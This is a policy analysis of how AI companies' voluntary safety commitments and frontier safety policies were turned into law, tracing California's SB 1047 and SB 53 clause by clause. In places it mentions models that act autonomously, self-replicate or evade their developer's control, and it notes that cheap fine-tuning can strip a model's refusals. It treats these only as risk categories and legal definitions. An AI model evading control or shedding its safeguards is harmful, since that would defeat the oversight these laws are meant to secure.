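# How Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Become Law, and Which Technical Distinctions Are Lost

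## What AI companies promised, and how a promise becomes a legal duty

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software and answer expert questions in many fields. In 2023 these companies began to publish safety promises. They said they would test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and hold them back if the companies' precautions fell short. No law required them to do so. In 2025 and 2026 legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote parts of these promises into law, and the European Union published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act.

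Codification means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty, or into an officially recognised way of meeting one. The people who wrote the original promises drew technical distinctions that mattered to their work, such as between what a model can do with its safeguards removed and what an ordinary user can get it to do. Legislators then had to find words that a regulator could enforce and that enough of their colleagues and the industry would accept. Only some of the distinctions survived intact, and identifying them requires knowing fairly exactly what the companies had promised.

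### What a frontier safety policy contains

The most detailed promises are in frontier safety policies, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Scaling AI Safely*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces their common structure to the model evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, which outlined it in September 2023 and had helped Anthropic write its first policy.

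In that first version, Anthropic (2023) covered only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic thought this could happen in two ways: people could misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or a model could act autonomously and spread in ways its makers never intended. Three months later, the beta version of OpenAI's framework (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.

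For each risk, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards. OpenAI graded every category as low, medium, high or critical. One way for a model to reach "high" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk was to give enough help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat. If it could help anyone at all to create one, the grade was "critical". Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials.

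Evaluations are the tests that show where a model stands on such a scale. Both companies timed them partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic promised to test every three months and also after every fourfold increase in "effective" compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still hold the dangerous knowledge, so testers have to work to bring out its best performance. They also can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual substitute, which is to give the model an easier task, such as answering questions about biology.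 Testers reason that a model that does poorly on this task could hardly stand in for an expert adviser. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous.

Deployment safeguards limit what people can get out of a model in use, by training it to refuse, monitoring requests, or restricting who has access. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can train the refusals away, so a company needs security even for a model it never releases. For its more dangerous class of models, Anthropic extended the deployment safeguards to use by its own staff, and promised to monitor that use and keep logs of it for at least 30 days. OpenAI used a model's risk score after safeguards to determine whether it could deploy the model, and the score before safeguards to determine how tightly it would guard the weights.

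The last part is a promise to stop. OpenAI promised to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind's commitment was more flexible. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the company's early framework did not match particular safeguards to particular thresholds, so the company could choose them case by case, and that the framework also allowed it to add further protocols instead of pausing.

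### One commitment, step by step

Together, these parts form what the Carnegie Endowment calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays release or further development until they are. People who expected dangerous models within a year and sceptics who expected none for decades could both accept this, since the sceptics would expect it to require little beyond running the tests.

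Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3, the level above its models of 2023, shows how much detail the "if" can hold. A model crossed it if access "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". The increase needs a baseline, and Anthropic chose what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison on purpose, so that a rival's dangerous release could not excuse its own. It also counted any ability that someone could bring out with further training or tools costing less than 1% of the original training run. That budget is almost certainly enough to remove a model's refusals, so a model earned no credit for refusing at this stage. (There was a separate trigger for autonomy: a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication.)

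Because a training run can overshoot a threshold between two tests, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a point where the real threshold was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. Suppose the tests first trigger at compute level T, which puts the real threshold at about 6T. In the worst case, the company tests just before T and finds nothing. The next test comes just before 4T, when compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching the real threshold. This margin holds only if capability keeps pace with effective compute and the tests trigger where they should, and Anthropic acknowledged that designing them was "still a nascent area of research".

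If a test triggered, Anthropic could continue training only if the ASL-3 security measures were already in place. Otherwise, it would pause training and examine the model. If the test had given a false alarm, the company would write better tests. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down the weights and call in senior managers, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

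Before release, leading experts also had to attack the finished system with its safeguards on, known as red-teaming, and fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this to take many dozens of hours per topic. The policy therefore had two different tests, one of what the model could do and one of whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic backed both tests with a commitment to "pause the scaling" of models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

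The policy was still a promise, and Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. The company also said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near.

### What companies promised governments

Companies had made broader promises before any of these policies existed. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to red-team their models internally and with outside experts; share information about risks with one another and with governments; protect unreleased weights; reward outsiders who report flaws; help users recognise AI-generated sound and images; publish reports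 on what their models can and cannot do; prioritise research on social harms such as bias; and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

The red-teaming commitment covered much the same dangers as the later company policies, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. However, it set no threshold, and the companies promised to test for these dangers without committing to a particular response if they found them. The research organisation GovAI observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explicitly state how the results would inform a decision to release a model.

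The scope of the commitments was also loose, and it changed within weeks. In July they applied to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. For a company well behind the leaders, the new wording covered its next model, which the old wording might never have covered.

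The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. No federal statute had followed by June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the states acted first.

If-then commitments entered an intergovernmental text in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including Zhipu.ai in China, Mistral AI in France and the large American developers, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They reaffirmed the substance of the White House list as current best practice. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable"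 unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

That pledge is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. A threshold may rest on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people use the model, so two companies can both honour the pledge while measuring different things. The commitment on outside scrutiny is weaker. Companies will explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company that involved nobody could satisfy the commitment by saying so.

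The pledge did produce such frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But on quality, the Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments, cited by CSIS, gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

### How far companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest check on the 2023 commitments. They scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Using the commitments' own wording, they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator.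 They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

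The scores are better read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm, which was very little for weight security. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, since companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements and some secrecy about them is sensible. Some signatories also build few models of their own, and so have little to guard. Scores can also be too high. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is due in large part to companies that got full marks because they made no such models. The White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of their own initial disagreement to ambiguous wording, such as what would count as a company having advanced privacy. The four researchers had to argue over a quarter of the cases even with a detailed rubric, so a regulator with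 the same text would have struggled to prove a breach.

### Three routes from promise to law

Legislators can copy a practice into the statute itself. The EU's AI Act does this in outline. According to CSIS's summary, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company cannot escape these duties by editing its own policy. But the drafters have to choose words that will still make sense several generations of models later, and correcting a bad choice takes further legislation.

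California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly uses a different method, which is to make a company follow its own document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then do what it has published. The legislature chose topics the framework must cover, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold, but the developer decides what to say about them. A voluntary policy thus becomes enforceable, while the company still largely controls its content. The duty is only as strict as the framework, and companies have some reason to write less down than they did when nobody could hold them to it. SB 53 also combines the two methods by setting some duties directly,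 such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, spells out measures for meeting the AI Act's broad duties on the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it makes compliance easier to prove. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under Article 55(2) of the Act, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its binding obligations, while a developer that does not sign must find another way to demonstrate this.

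A legislature's choice of route depends partly on what it can pass. CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them state bills, and found that the most demanding proposals had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 hope that companies would try out if-then commitments voluntarily and so give regulators a tested model. But a law that passes because it resembles what the leading companies already do will require little new of them. Its main effects will be to make those practices harder to abandon and to extend them to developers who had promised nothing.

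### Four fates of a technical distinction

Anthropic and OpenAI both separated what a model can do without safeguards from whether the safeguards hold. In legislation, this distinction is *kept* if the law requires a test of each, in terms an engineer would recognise. It is *narrowed* if the law requires both tests but for fewer models, risks or occasions, for instance only before public release. It becomes a *disclosure topic* if a developer must describe whether and how it runs each test, but need not run either. It is *dropped* if the law tells developers to test their models without separating the two questions, or does not mention testing.

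A disclosure requirement can become a duty to act where the law also obliges a company to follow its published framework. A company that describes both tests in its framework as its practice must then carry them out, but it can avoid this duty by not describing them that way. Legislatures don't always start the weakening of commitments. More than a year before California's law passed, the Seoul signatories had already reduced their commitment on outside scrutiny to explaining how, "if at all", it would take place.

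A law can drop a distinction made in a voluntary commitment without making anyone less safe. The company may continue the practice anyway, because it is useful or because another law requires it. CSIS notes that largely the same few firms face all of these frameworks, so a developer that escapes a duty in California may still have it in Europe. General wording can also cover a specific case. For example, a duty to mitigate catastrophic risk could apply to a company that stores a dangerous model carelessly, even if the statute never mentions weights.

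Some of the lost distinctions were not ready to be written into law. In 2023, OpenAI described its own risk levels as speculative. Anthropic's autonomy trigger depended on a particular list of tasks and a 50% pass mark. This was a reasonable first attempt, but it would have been odd to put it in a statute, where the people revising it could no longer change it. Bengio and colleagues describe the general difficulty as an evidence dilemma: governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

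Still, if the law omits a distinction, a company can later abandon the practice without breaking the law, and an outsider who notices has no legal ground for complaint. Whether safety has suffered depends on what the company does, which the wording of a statute cannot settle. The same caution applies to distinctions that the law keeps. The White House commitments on model weights included limiting access to staff whose jobs required it, but eleven of the sixteen signatories published nothing to show that they had complied.

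## California's SB 1047: the first attempt and its veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener tried to make frontier safety policies compulsory with Senate Bill 1047, introduced on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The large companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models, but Wiener (2024) argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that such promises could change with a company's leadership or under competitive pressure.

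The bill centered on a "safety and security protocol", which Anthropic (2024) told legislators was broadly similar in spirit to its own policy and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the final version, a developer had to write a protocol before training a model, follow it, publish it with sensitive parts redacted, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill went beyond disclosure by setting a standard for the protections in the protocol and forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went through eight rounds of amendment by 3 July and more in August. Many of the changes concerned that standard or the models and copies it covered.

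### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" (a qualifier the drafters later removed), or one likely to match such a model on the usual benchmarks. It also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. A company that trained an equally capable model with less computation would therefore still have had to comply.

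The enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047*, the version both houses passed, contains neither benchmark clause. It would have covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer using average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, while the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

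Wiener added the cost floor to keep startups outside the bill's scope. Y Combinator, which funds young companies, had also complained that a threshold based on the number of operations might not track the abilities or risks of future models. Wiener answered that the threshold was a filter. The models then on the market all fell below it, and testers had already examined them. The evidence suggested that many such models could not cause critical harm. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting the state update the definition. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models over time.

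The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, objected that many startups had raised well over $100 million to train their models. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model, and startups usually need their funding for more than that.

The benchmark clauses would have been hard to apply because a developer had to know whether the law covered its model before training, when there was no model to test. But without those clauses, coverage depended entirely on the resources used to train a model.

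### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The main duties in the February bill depended on whether a model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to cause one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. The list included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons causing mass casualties; cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure; at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of comparable severity.

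This definition resembled Anthropic's 2023 threshold in two ways. The baseline excluded other covered models, and a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to elicit it. The February bill thus kept the distinction between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow, in nearly the terms the companies' own testers used.

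The duties in the enrolled bill concerned whether a model could cause or "materially enable" a "critical harm", the earlier draft's term for the catastrophes themselves. Legislators kept the $500 million figure but added mass casualties as an alternative. They narrowed the autonomous category to cases where the model acted with limited human oversight and the equivalent human crime involved intent, recklessness or gross negligence. They also kept the catch-all for comparable harms, which Anthropic had asked them to delete.

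In his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, explained that because of the word "materially", the original developer would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The word "ordinary" meant that if a model combined obscure virology papers as an expert would, its developer could not defend itself by pointing out that the papers were public.

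Before using or releasing a model, a developer still had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling critical harm, and separately take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer's protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. An engineer could still recognise the separate tests for capability and safeguards, but the protocol's testing procedure could now take safeguards into account "as appropriate", and the bill no longer mentioned outside experts trying to bring out hidden abilities.

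The February bill required developers to set out specific tests before training, in enough detail for others to repeat them. Anthropic objected that training can take months and that companies were still learning how to test. The August amendments instead required developers to record the specific tests before deployment.

The bill became stricter in one respect. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the July version did not mention private use, which left it unclear how the bill applied to in-house models. The enrolled bill applied the testing duty and the ban on unreasonable risk to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. That would have included a company's use of an unreleased model for its own work.

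### From certification to reasonable care

The February version of the bill would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, leaving a margin for safety and for later modifications. A model could also qualify if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one that already qualified as safe. After certifying its reasons under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, the developer would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

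A developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and adopt a protocol. The bill also prohibited the developer from starting training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The bill therefore had the same if-then structure as the company policies, with a safety margin like Anthropic's and a legal duty to stop.

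In April the California Legislature renamed this route a "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly privacy committee proposed removing it, so that every covered developer would face the full set of duties. By July the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz called "reasonable assurance" vague, since the bill's only explanation was that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

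The penalty of perjury caused a separate dispute. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to prison just for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. On 1 July Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not qualify. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted this, but still objected to making officers swear to judgments about uncertain risks. It expected lawyers to list every conceivable risk in the certificates, making them less informative. This objection was stronger than the one about prison, and it would apply to almost any mandatory risk disclosure.

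Anthropic wanted the references to perjury removed as well, and Wiener removed them in August. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Reasonable assurance requires a developer to have good grounds for believing that its model is acceptably safe, while reasonable care requires it to do what a reasonable person would do in its place. If the available tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a careful developer might meet the standard of care but be unable to give assurance. Calvin justified the change by arguing that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who defended the bill in *Lies and deception*, described the new standard as lower.

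To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Anthropic's letter had asked for the quality of the protocol to count, but the February bill already included a very similar list as guidance for drafting jury instructions. Comparing developers would have let the legal standard rise as the industry improved, but also fall if the leading companies all became careless.

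Anthropic had asked for much more. It wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols, with the state enforcing little beyond honesty unless a catastrophe happened or was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting its own policy, and the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities.

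Legislators accepted part of this. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division and, except for whistleblower violations, limited civil penalties against developers to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. But they kept the annual audits and let the Attorney General seek a court order before any harm had occurred. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own version and the original, and said the benefits likely outweighed the costs, though it was not certain.

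The February bill's explicit ban on starting a dangerous training run was also gone by then. Some companies had promised to stop both development and deployment if their safeguards fell short, but the enrolled bill's explicit ban covered only deployment and internal use.

### Shutting down copies that the developer does not hold

The February bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which meant almost any individual or organisation. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, might therefore have needed to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers.

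No developer can shut down other people's copies of a model, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it offline. A developer could add a remote off-switch to the accompanying software, but users could remove it, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that attackers could exploit it. If the definition covered those copies, the objection was correct, and the duty would have amounted to a ban on open release.

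Wiener denied ever intending this. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the first fix, made in June, which exempted models available under a licence not granted at the licensor's discretion. Most open-source licences fit that description. By 1 July Wiener was telling critics that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied in August that this limit applied only to derivatives, and that the wording still covered every original model, whoever controlled it. The enrolled bill resolved this by limiting a full shutdown to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

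In a letter to Wiener, US Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, and many businesses build on such models. The enrolled bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

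The amended duty was workable, but it no longer applied after a dangerous model had spread, when a shutdown would be hardest. The bill did require operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. For other released copies, the main protection was the developer's decision about whether to release the weights.

### Answering for what others fine-tune

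The February bill treated a modified copy of a model as a derivative of the original, however much someone had changed it. It required the original developer to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from using a derivative to cause a critical harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop releasing their models, and Wiener promised to limit developers' liability for copies that others had substantially fine-tuned (trained further on new data). Setting that limit took several attempts.

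| Version | When a fine-tuned copy became a new model |
| --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Never |
| June 2024 | Fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute |
| July 2024 | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | Fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater |
| Enrolled bill | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

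The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the June change under the heading "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The August amendments added the $10 million floor to protect open-source developers, and Calvin stressed that no agency could alter it. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have had no duties as a developer, which answered Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way.

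Summaries of the bill often leave out the compute half of the final test. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to congressional critics by the bill's supporters, mentions only the $10 million threshold. Under the enrolled text, a run that cost $12 million but used 2 × 10^25 operations would have left responsibility with the original developer, because the compute threshold was 3 × 10^25. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so at those prices the compute threshold would usually have been the harder one to meet.

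The enrolled text also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Under a literal reading, cheaper fine-tuning produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative, although cheap fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals. A court might have avoided this result, since the bill called for a liberal reading and its testing duties covered modifications of any size.

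Critics argued more broadly that a developer cannot foresee what strangers will do to its model. But it can try the obvious modifications first, in the spirit of Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example by fine-tuning a copy until it stops refusing and then testing what that copy can do. This will not reveal every later use, but the enrolled bill required only reasonable care. Such testing is a weaker answer to the critics when someone spends a few million dollars adding specialist biological data that the developer has never seen. For very large modifications, those above the threshold, the bill transferred responsibility to the company that made them.

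Open-weight developers would still have carried a heavier burden, because publishing a model's weights means losing control of refusals, monitoring and account bans. Without those safeguards, which a company that keeps its weights can rely on, a developer has to show that the underlying model is not too dangerous. That difference comes from the technology, but the burden was fair only if the tests were sound, and Lofgren argued that standardised tests for critical harm did not yet exist. She also cited a federal report from that summer, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic approach.

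### The governor's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress.

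Newsom was right that the bill had a gap, since it would not have covered a model trained mainly on biological data with far less than 10^26 operations. The benchmark clauses in the February version would probably have excluded it too, because they compared general performance. But the bill used size only to determine which developers had to test their models and take precautions. The precautions depended on the risk, as Newsom said he wanted.

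Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored where a model is used makes more sense for AI systems that help decide on loans or medical treatment than for the dangers this bill addressed, since someone seeking help with a weapon could use an ordinary chatbot. And if the bill covered too few models, the natural remedy was to cover more. Wiener made a similar complaint, quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

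On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its report in June 2025, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Anthropic endorsed that bill, preferring its disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

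## California's SB 53: what happened to each definition

The working group that Governor Newsom set up after his veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The report bases its advice on the principle of "trust but verify". It argues that companies know more than anyone else about their own models, so the state should require them to share what they know and make sure that others can check it. It cites the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid the evidence, as one cautionary example.

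They advised that any threshold based on training compute serve as an "initial filter" for finding developers that might need closer scrutiny. They cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of a company, such as its size, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek had shown in China, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. Since any measure would become outdated, they wanted a way to replace the measure itself as well as update the number. Finally, they told legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines.

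The Senate had already passed Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, by 37–0 on 28 May. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Assembly later added the bill's main duties on AI developers. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic and Redwood Research, which does technical work on AI safety, supported it. The opponents were mostly trade associations.

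The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published an analysis for a hearing on 16 July that prints the bill line by line, with the amendments Wiener had just accepted. Most of those amendments made the bill stricter. By 5 September the bill was much weaker, and that version became law. The committee's second analysis lists what legislators had narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. But opponents can also be right about the technology, and the July analysis reprints a long letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, so readers can compare what they asked for, and why, with what they got.

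### What a developer has to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September, begins with a finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting is not always consistent or sufficient. The law requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks. It applies this term to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

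Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, internal use and the security of model weights. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

The company must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses.

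All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of how they assess the risks of using their own models internally. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers and violations without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

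Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and go up to $1 million each. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no civil penalty under that clause if they fail to.

### Dangerous capability becomes catastrophic risk

In July the bill defined "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" separately. A model had a dangerous capability if it could do any of four things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention; or evade the control of its developer or user. A catastrophic risk was a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage involving a dangerous capability.

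Separating capability from risk matters to people who test models. A capability is a property of the model, and testers can try to measure it. Risk also depends on the safeguards, who has access and what those people want to do. The July amendments let a developer set thresholds for either but required it to assess both.

The trade groups complained that the bill's terms overlapped and were confusing, and legislators folded the first definition into the second. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

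- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law still requires a framework to cover the thresholds a company uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". But only capabilities linked to one of these three kinds of incident now count, and the list is narrower than it was in July.

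The biggest loss concerns cyberattacks. The July bill counted attacks in which a model assisted, but the law counts only those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in a power grid's software, directs the attack itself, and does $2 billion of damage. This was plainly the kind of catastrophe the July bill addressed. The enrolled definition probably excludes it, because people were in charge throughout. Yet companies do track this danger. The committee's July analysis quoted Google's threshold for cyber capability, which a model reaches if it can significantly assist with high-impact attacks and so cut their cost by a factor of ten or more.

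The trade groups reasonably objected to the July wording because ordinary software can also "assist in a cyberattack". The drafters could have dealt with this by requiring expert-level assistance, as they did for weapons, but they removed assistance from the cyber category.

They also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which had appeared next to "single incident", a combination the trade groups called contradictory. Without those words, it is unclear whether the definition would cover a model that carried out thousands of small thefts totaling $1 billion.

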